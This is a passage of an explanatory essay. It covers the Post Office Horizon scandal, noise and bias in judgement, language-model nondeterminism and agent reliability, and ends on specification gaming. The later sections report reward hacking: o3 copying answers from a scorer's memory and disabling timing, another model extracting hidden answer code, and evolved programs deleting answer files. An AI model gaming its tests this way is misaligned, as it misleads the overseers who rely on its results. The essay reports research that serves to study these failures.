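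At the trial, the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, offered a defence of the system that allowed for bugs. He called an error "transient" if the Post Office later corrected the branch's accounts, and he expected the normal correction process to catch most errors. His defence had some merit. Fujitsu ran automatic checks for some faults, and the Post Office did correct the accounts of branches that the mismatch bug had affected. But postmasters still had to notice some problems themselves. One report of the mismatch bug began with a call from a postmaster who had a £109 discrepancy. Worden also agreed with the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 distinct bugs that had left lasting discrepancies in branch accounts.

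Most of Horizon's figures must have been right, since it handled about 6 million transactions a day. But the courts saw branches with shortfalls that nobody could explain, not a random sample, and a bug that creates false shortfalls puts innocent people in that group. As an invented example, suppose 12,000 branches use a system, and in one year bugs create false shortfalls in 60 of them and staff steal from another 60. The system is then right about 99.5% of the branches, yet half of the shortfalls are false. A low error rate across all branches is therefore little help in judging whether a particular postmaster is guilty. A court would need the error rate among branches with unexplained shortfalls.

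### Why remote access mattered

The prosecutions also depended on the assumption that only people in the branch could have caused the loss. For years the Post Office denied that anyone else could alter a branch's records. The 2019 trial established that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, change or delete transactions without the postmaster's knowledge. In Legacy Horizon, a transaction they inserted could look as though it had come from the branch's own counter.

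Fraser mentions one occasion when Fujitsu entered a correction directly into a branch's accounts to undo the effect of the mismatch bug. Staff could change records, but this does not show that they caused any particular shortfall. Still, if someone else could make an entry that looked like the postmaster's, the entry alone could not prove that the postmaster had made it, so anyone who relied on Horizon was also trusting the people who had access to it.

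### The presumption that a computer was working

English criminal law made it easy to use Horizon's figures in court, because courts assume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this rule as a presumption of the common law, the law that judges have developed through their decisions.

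Until 2000 the rule was close to the opposite. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party that wanted to use a computer-produced document to prove a fact had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly at all relevant times, or that any fault could not have affected the document's accuracy. In practice a signed certificate was usually enough, and in 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working.

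The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69. It thought the section served no useful purpose and was becoming harder to comply with as computers grew more complex. It also accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from mistakes in the data people enter. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon in its branches.

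A defendant then had to point to some evidence that the computer had gone wrong before the prosecution had to prove that it was reliable. But a postmaster normally had only the shortfall itself and a firm belief that it was false, while Fujitsu held the fault reports.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, argued at her trial in October 2010 that Horizon was unreliable. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Jenkins had written his report on the mismatch bug on 29 September, but the Post Office did not give it to her defence. The bug could not have caused her shortfalls, which were from before 2010, but the report would have shown the jury that Horizon could produce a false balance without warning the postmaster. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

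Many cases ended without any dispute about the computer. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry thinks it very likely that prosecutors charged many people with both theft and false accounting. Defence lawyers would have told these defendants that a theft conviction would probably mean immediate prison, whereas pleading guilty to false accounting would probably bring a suspended or community sentence. An innocent postmaster who could not explain the shortfall therefore had a strong reason to plead guilty, and nobody then tested Horizon's figures. The belief that Horizon was right helped to convict people even when no judge or jury had to apply the presumption.

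### Quashed convictions and unfinished inquiries

In January 2024 a television drama about the case caused public anger, and in May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. The Act quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met conditions such as the type of offence and the use of Horizon in the branch, so each person did not have to appeal. Scotland passed its own law. According to Flinders in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*, the government set out to overturn about 900 convictions. More than 100 people had already won individual appeals.

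The Act does not cover people convicted on figures from Capture, a program that some branches used in the 1990s. Forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had also caused shortfalls. As of early 2026, no court had overturned a Capture conviction, though the Criminal Cases Review Commission had sent one case to the Court of Appeal, that of Patricia Owen. She was convicted in 1998 of stealing £6,000 and died in 2003.

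By 30 September 2026, over 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in Horizon compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government also announced an independent investigation into software that branches used before Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reported in May 2026 that police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution. Police aimed to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but said they needed almost twice as many investigators to do it.

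The public inquiry has not finished either. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation, and leaves the detailed evidence about who knew of the bugs to later volumes. Williams (2026) said in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that he would publish the other five volumes together and was still some months from completing them. In November the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website still listed only the first.

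### Whether to keep the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, said that accepting digital evidence with "no questions asked" could devastate people's lives, as Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reported.

The main argument for keeping the presumption is that dropping it would take too much time and effort. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) notes that prosecutors use computer evidence in everything from complex fraud to driving offences, which they prosecute in large numbers. If they had to prove that every breath-testing device, till and phone record was reliable, they would spend most of that effort on machines that work and that nobody disputes. Defendants could also exploit faults that made no difference.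 In a drink-driving case that reached the House of Lords in 1997, the defence relied on an error in the breath-testing machine's clock, although this did not affect the alcohol reading. The criminal courts have little time to spare, as the Ministry of Justice's *Landmark bill to deliver swifter justice for victims* (2026) put the number of waiting cases at 80,000 and estimated that 90% of crime involves some digital evidence.

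Critics reply that a better rule need not be expensive. According to *Recommendations to Government*, Alistair Kelman and James Christie sent the ministry a joint proposal for a very short change to the law, which they expect to pay for itself. The Horizon case supports the critics' view, because Fujitsu already had fault reports and lists of known errors, and handing those over when a defendant disputes a figure costs far less than proving that a large program is sound. The case also undermines the Law Commission's reasoning, since the suspense account bug came from data that the system should have deleted, and a postmaster could neither detect it at once nor cause it by typing the wrong number.

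Bringing back section 69 would probably not be enough. It was still in force when the court convicted Owen, and a manager who sincerely believed in Horizon could have signed a certificate that it was working. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated. The ministry has also warned, as Legal Cheek noted, that new rules of evidence would not stop a prosecutor from deliberately withholding documents. A right to challenge the computer is useful to a defendant only if the prosecution hands over the records that show its faults.

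The presumption appears not to have changed by the autumn of 2026, although the government has said that any reform should also suit AI. The *Probable Futures* submission argues that this need is already pressing, because the criminal justice system uses learned systems to identify suspects and generative AI to write witness statements and crime reports. In July 2026 the government accepted a recommendation to legislate so that police can use AI to review evidence. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* describes tools that would sort and summarise millions of files that officers now go through by hand. A defendant may then have to ask for the error records of both the software that produced the evidence and the software that selected it.

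## People, formulas and language models asked the same question twice

For more than a decade, the Post Office believed Horizon's records over the people who ran its branches. This fitted a common belief that machines are more predictable than people. One way to test that belief is to ask a person and a machine the same question twice and see whose answers change. Psychologists have done this with professionals for decades, and researchers now do it with language models.

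### Clinicians against formulas

Early studies looked at the accuracy of people and formulas rather than their consistency. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' judgement with formulas. A typical formula multiplied each fact about a case by a weight and added up the results, as Samuel's checkers program did with the features of a position. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the example of predicting how highly a faculty would rate its new PhDs from their test scores, grades and letters of recommendation. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in every study Meehl reviewed, even though in several the experts also had information that the formula lacked. (Meehl had counted one study in the experts' favour, but a later check of its statistics made it a tie.)

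*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled the results of 136 studies that compared clinicians with formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they did substantially better than the clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones.

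In medicine, the few studies that compare doctors directly with diagnostic rules have rarely found the rules superior. Often the two just use different thresholds, so one misses fewer sick patients and the other sends fewer healthy ones for tests. Meehl himself pointed out that a formula might predict very well whether a certain professor goes to the cinema each week, but will fail in the week he breaks his leg, because it has no term for broken legs. An expert who hears about the leg can overrule the formula, but experts tend to see such exceptions too often, and their corrections can then make the predictions worse.

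Lewis Goldberg's work suggests one reason why the formulas do well. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), he used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's own ratings from the scores. He did not use the correct diagnoses to fit the formulas, so each formula could reflect only how that psychologist usually weighed the scores. Yet Goldberg found that "models of the men are generally more valid than the men themselves", even when he built the models on a small set of cases and tested man and model on new ones.

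The formula copies a psychologist's usual weighting and leaves out the occasions when he departed from it. If those departures had reflected real insight into particular patients, the formula would have done worse than the psychologist. Since it generally did better, they were mostly mistakes. But making the psychologists perfectly consistent removed very little of their error. On average, their ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnosis, and the formulas raised that to 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

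### Measuring the noise in professional judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the chance variation in people's judgements noise. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) measured it at two financial firms with a "noise audit". Managers at each firm wrote several realistic cases. About 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other then put a dollar value on two to four of them, without knowing that the exercise was about consistency. For every pair of people who judged the same case, the researchers divided the difference between the two values by their average. If one person said $600 and the other $1,000, the $400 difference divided by the $800 average gave 50%.

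Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%. The average difference was 48% at the first firm and 60% at the second. People with at least five years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else.

Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a similar audit of an insurance company in their 2021 book, also called *Noise*. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, 48 underwriters, the employees who set premiums, took part in 2015. The median difference between two underwriters on the same case was 55%, for example when one set a premium of $9,500 and the other $16,700. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that the claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts, and the median answer was 10%.

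These audits compared different people, so they do not show that any single underwriter is erratic; the prices could differ because one is always cautious and another always bold. A customer whose file is assigned by chance could not predict the price even then, but a manager who knows both underwriters could. Researchers have also tested individuals by asking them the same question twice. Kahneman and colleagues cite software developers who estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, and whose estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists assessed the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.61.

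People can also be very consistent. Kahneman and colleagues count the work of bank and post office clerks as noise-free, because strict rules decide each case. They also found little noise among chess masters and experienced drivers, who learn from quick and clear feedback. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that even fingerprint matching has some noise, though much less than performance ratings. How predictable people are depends heavily on the job. A clerk who applies a fixed fee table is close to a programmed system, so comparing an underwriter with a calculator mostly compares two kinds of task.

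### When a consistent error is worse

Noise is one of two kinds of error. The other is bias, the amount by which the average answer misses the truth. Kahneman gave the relation between them on the podcast Clearer Thinking:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error is the average of the squares of the errors, and noise here is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread around their average. The formula holds because any single error has two parts:

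answer − truth = (average answer − truth) + (answer − average answer)

The first part is the bias, which is the same for every answer. The second part varies but averages zero. Squaring their sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The product also averages zero, so on average only the two squares remain.

Suppose the true value of something is 100. A formula always gives 112, so its bias is 12, its noise is 0 and its mean squared error is 144. People answer 103 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, so their mean squared error is 9 + 225 = 234. By this measure the formula is more accurate on a single case, although its average answer is four times as far from the truth.

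Now suppose a different person independently judges each of 100 such cases. The formula overstates every case by 12, so its errors sum to 1,200. The people's bias adds up to 300, but their noise partly cancels, growing only with the square root of the number of cases, to 15 × 10 = 150. Their errors therefore sum to about 300, give or take 150.

| | Formula | One person per case | Average of two people per case |
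|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Noise | 0 | 15 | 10.6 |
| Mean squared error on one case | 144 | 234 | 121.5 |
| Total error over 100 cases | 1,200 | about 300, give or take 150 | about 300, give or take 106 |

People already do better than the formula over two cases. The square of the formula's total error is 24² = 576, while the people's is 36 + 450 = 486 on average. If two people judge each case and their answers are averaged, they beat the formula even on one case. Kahneman made a similar point in an interview reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), saying that averaging 12 underwriters would remove the noise and leave the bias. Averaging 12 independent answers would actually divide the noise by about 3.5, not remove it entirely.

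Whether it helps that errors cancel out depends on how the answers are used. If a company adds up 100 estimates to decide how much cash to hold, only the total matters, and the people in the example are the better choice. But an insurer that charges one customer too much and another too little loses on both, because the first goes elsewhere and the second costs more than he pays. According to strategy+business, a senior executive at the audited insurer counted both losses when estimating what noise cost the company. Similarly, a judge who gives one prisoner two years too many does not correct that by giving the next two years too few. In such cases, one error doesn't undo the harm of another, so the formula is the better choice despite its bias.

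Noise is easier to find than bias. Kahneman and colleagues point out that anyone can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by comparing answers with each other. A noise audit would find nothing wrong with the formula that always gives 112, just as a postmaster could learn little by printing the same balance from Horizon again. Somebody has to compare the formula's answer with the truth to find the error. They can then fix it by subtracting 12 from every answer, but nobody can remove a person's noise this way.

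### Why a language model's answers vary

Kahneman and colleagues wrote in 2016 that, unlike people, "a formula will always return the same output for any given input". Language models also consist of arithmetic, but in ordinary use most of them can return different outputs for the same input.

Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, and here a token is a word or a piece of one. The network gives every possible next token a score, z, and a program turns the scores into probabilities:

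probability of a token = e^(z/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

T is the temperature, which the developer or user can set in many systems. The program then draws a token at random according to the probabilities. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a 73% chance at a temperature of 1, an 88% chance at 0.5 and a 62% chance at 2. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting programs take the token with the highest score every time.

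A language model's output can change between identical requests even at temperature zero, when there is no random draw to vary it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and wrote 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They first differed at his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

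The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits of most numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A computer that kept three digits would get 1,250 for 1,230 + 23.4 instead of 1,253.4. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

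Thinking Machines Lab showed that the order in which a chip's processing units finish does not explain why a language model can answer the same question differently. Engineers had often blamed this order, which can change each time because many units work at once. When the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, every digit matched.

The number of other people using the service changes between one request and the next. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. When the batch is large, each processing unit can do a whole sum by itself, but when it is small, the program may split a sum among several units to keep them busy. The additions then happen in a different order, which changes the last digits of the result. Usually this has no visible effect. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one the model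 picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

The server as a whole is therefore repeatable, since the same set of requests always gives the same set of answers. But one user cannot see the other users' requests, and so cannot repeat them. Postmasters had the same difficulty with Horizon's Callendar Square bug.

### What repeatable arithmetic fixes

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts about Feynman then came out identical, but the new routines were slower. A test on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after some improvement. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work to add a repeatable mode to SGLang, an open-source program for running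 language models.

Repeatability lets an engineer reproduce a strange answer and look for its cause. It also helps with training by reward, in which one program runs the model to produce answers and another adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers were. If the two programs round differently, the model is in effect learning from answers that a slightly different model gave. In one test by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training without a correction for this mismatch. When both programs used identical arithmetic, training ran smoothly with no correction.

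Repeatable answers are not necessarily right. If the top-scoring answer to a question is wrong, a repeatable model at temperature zero gives that answer every time, which turns noise into bias for that question. It also removes the warning a user gets when an ordinary chatbot, asked twice, gives two different dates. Repeatability applies only to identical wording. A reworded question is a new input even if its meaning is the same, and few customers would type a request exactly as the tester did.

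### Giving an agent the same task five times

Small variations can matter more in an agent, because it acts on its outputs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but the reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did not support that setting.

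They measured consistency separately from success. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and its overall score is the average over all the tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, and so do five failures. Four out of five give 0.36, and three out of five give only 0.04.

Two agents with the same success rate can therefore differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one always succeeds at the same 80% of its tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task. The first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36. An employer can find out which tasks the first agent fails at and give those to someone else. The employer can predict how often the second agent will fail but not on which attempts, so somebody has to check every result.

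Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, and the newest did not reliably do better on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

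The researchers also had a model reword each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, just as one customer might ask to cancel a subscription and another to end a plan. The effect on success varied widely between models. The latest models handled rewording slightly better, but many still did worse. Surprisingly, most agents' success rates barely fell when the researchers made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

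Unpredictable failures would do less harm if agents could identify the tasks they were likely to fail. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that succeeded at 70% of its tasks and reported 70% confidence in every one would be perfectly calibrated and still give users no way to tell which results to check. So Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether agents reported higher confidence when they succeeded than when they failed. This had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones.

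The two sets of tasks cover little of what agents do. The researchers also used only one written program around the models for each set, so the results may depend on that program. The findings still count against the belief that language-model agents are predictable because they are machines. They do not show whether an agent is less predictable than the employee it might replace. To find out, an employer would have to give the employee the same tasks several times too.

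### Comparing models with people

People and models are hard to compare fairly, because a person asked the same question an hour later remembers the first answer and may repeat it out of pride, whereas a model without stored memory has no record of it. The existing figures also measure different things. A premium that varies by 55% is a serious disagreement, but many of the 80 texts about Feynman may have differed only in phrasing. Where they first diverged, both versions were true, because Queens is part of New York City.

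For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, gave them a long social survey and repeated it two weeks later. A language model given each person's interview then predicted that person's survey answers. Its predictions were 85% as accurate as people were at matching their own answers the second time. The experiment tested how well a model can imitate a person, so it gives little evidence of how steady the model is. But its scoring method is sensible for such tests, because it measures a machine against how well people agree with themselves instead of against perfect agreement.

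People and models also differ in how far their errors spread. In a firm with 48 underwriters, each has different habits, so some of their mistakes cancel out. If the firm replaces them with one model, a customer's quote no longer depends on which underwriter handles the file, but any bias in the model affects every quote. Adding a second model would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

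### Bias and noise in the failures of AI

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues applied the same split between bias and noise to models. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. In most tests, they asked the same model each question at least 30 times. On a multiple-choice question, a model that keeps choosing the same wrong option has a bias, and one whose answer changes between runs has variance, which is the square of the noise. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. In the worked example above, it would be 0 for the formula and 96% (225 ÷ 234) for the people.

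Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This could be partly because hard questions take longer, so the researchers also divided the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but more of their error came from variance. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time.

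Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even as a model's answers become steadier. If squared bias falls from 20 to 2 and variance from 20 to 8, that share rises from 50% to 80%. Small networks trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface showed a similar pattern. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

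When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same, much as Kahneman expected for underwriters' judgments. Averaging helps when a model answers questions, but it doesn't work for actions such as issuing a refund, which an agent cannot repeat and average.

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, that is some reassurance about treachery, since a system that cannot keep to a plan would struggle to carry out a betrayal. But even if most of a model's failures were erratic, a few consistent ones could do more damage than all the rest. Nearly all the tests had a clear right answer, and the researchers believe that the models' training had rewarded what people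 wanted on such tasks. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting error could come to dominate as more capable models eliminate other kinds of error. That error would be a bias, so neither averaging the answers nor making the arithmetic repeatable would reduce it.

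## A trained boat-racing program that scored well and never finished

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and the program learned to drive in circles instead of finishing the race. The case has become a standard example of specification gaming, earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people who play try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would reflect a well-run race and included the game in a set of tests for programs that learn to race. The trained program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets,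 timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

OpenAI commented that such behaviour breaks the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable. Yet anyone who had watched the trained boat for a few minutes could have predicted what it would do next. OpenAI had not foreseen the strategy that training would produce, and, as with the bottle factory in Wiener's warning, that strategy did not serve the intended purpose.

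### How points strengthen a strategy

Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards, such as points in a game. In a typical version, a neural network takes in the picture on the screen and gives a probability for each possible action, such as steering left or right. The program then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. After each stretch of play, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by more points than usual become more likely in similar situations, and the others less likely.

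An example with invented numbers shows why the circling won. Suppose that a boat near the lagoon can race on, which earns 10 points by the end of the run, or circle, which earns 12. At first the program races on 90% of the time and circles 10% of the time, more or less by accident. A simple learning rule multiplies each probability by the points that choice earned, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

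race on: 0.9 × 10 = 9

circle: 0.1 × 12 = 1.2

new probability of circling = 1.2 ÷ (9 + 1.2) = 0.118

Each round multiplies the odds of circling by 1.2. The program circles about half the time after 12 rounds, 91% of the time after 25 and 99% after 40. Real training procedures use more complicated rules and have to estimate how much each choice will score, but they also shift the program toward the choice that scores higher.

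The rule doesn't refer to winning a race. If the designers awarded 5 extra points for finishing, racing on would earn 15, and the same rule would cut the probability of circling to 8.2% in the first round and towards zero after that. A loophole can also go undiscovered for a long time. If the program never happens to circle, the probability of circling is 0, and multiplying it by 12 leaves it at 0.

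DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn (DeepMind, 2020). Shaping rewards can change which strategy earns the most unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest case, the program gains points when it moves to a better position and loses the same number when it moves back. A boat that gained a point for each buoy it passed going forwards and lost one for each going backwards would earn nothing by returning to where it started.

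### Loopholes without a neural network

The same thing happens in digital evolution, where a program copies candidate solutions, changes the copies at random and keeps those that score best, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks, whose weights nobody can read. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose experiments surprised them.

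Several examples concern GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. Its candidates are ordinary program code, scored by the number of tests they pass. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed and wrote tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, candidates were scored on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score.

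The failure occurred because the search kept whatever scored best, and a useless program could satisfy the score more easily than a good one. Opacity was not the cause, since a programmer can see at once what is wrong with a line that returns an empty list. The arithmetic of the boat example also applies to breeding if a variant that scores 20% higher leaves 20% more copies. Lehman and colleagues picked their stories from 90 submissions as a kind of greatest hits, so the collection is weak evidence of how often such things happen.

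### A correct score and the wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong thing even when the scoring is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the program generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

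This is goal misgeneralisation. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points on every training level, so the score did not favour either, and going right seems to have been easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a badly specified reward. The CoastRunners boat scored well without finishing the race, whereas the CoinRun program scored poorly on the same measure used to train it.

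"Goal" here describes behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the system could do the intended task in the new setting but competently does something else. They do not assume that it represents a goal or wants anything. They found an example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They showed it ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out an expression such as j + o − 6. When they next asked for 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?"

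Even with a simple game, people can easily misjudge what a program has learned. To test whether the CoinRun program was heading right or heading for the end wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the program went straight through it all 114 times it got there. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues found that a program trained in the same way still got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels. This is weak evidence that the program was after the coin, because a crude script that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50% of levels, as the coin was often in its path.

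When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the program went for it far more often. But designers have to think of varying the coin's position, and a real task has many more features that might happen to coincide with success. Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve this with an algorithm that proposes goals and asks a person to choose. They report that it got the coin in 71.70% of levels, but the algorithm belongs to a company and outsiders cannot easily check it.

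### Language models that exploit their tests

By 2025 specification gaming had appeared in the most capable language models, where researchers usually call it reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives examples from its tests of programming and AI research in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one test, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. Its code instead found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory, returned it, and disabled the step the scorer needed to time it properly.

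METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. On a second set it was more than 43 times as common, and on one task there o3 did it in every run. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function in the second set, though those tasks may also have been harder. People who attempted METR's tasks for money had a reason to cheat too, and METR knows of only one who did so in a similar way. (A few cheated in simpler ways, such as starting their clock late.)

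The CoastRunners program had no information about what people wanted from a boat race. METR argues that o3 is different because it can describe what its users want. After o3 produced the plan for the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes. Telling o3 to solve a task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. In a small one-week replication that BlueDot published, clearer instructions also failed, but adding a line that threatened disqualification cut cheating from 10 runs out of 10 to 3 out of 10. The person who ran the replication could not explain why that line worked.

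Cheating can also make it hard to find out what a model is able to do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted cheating attempts.

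| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A model that cheats on a long task may or may not have been able to do it honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may underrate the model, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three resulting figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions. By November, another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that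 such capabilities were getting harder to measure.

Other testers have found cheating in many models, at very different rates. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. More capable models did not clearly cheat more, and the institute thinks that how developers train a model matters a good deal. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan found rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its own scenarios.

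These rates are hard to use for prediction because they depend heavily on the test. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that how often a model exploited them in one setting did not predict what it would do in another. Models responded differently even to loopholes of the same type. An employer who wants to know how often an agent will cheat at a particular job would have to test it on that job.

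### A fault in the instruction or in the method

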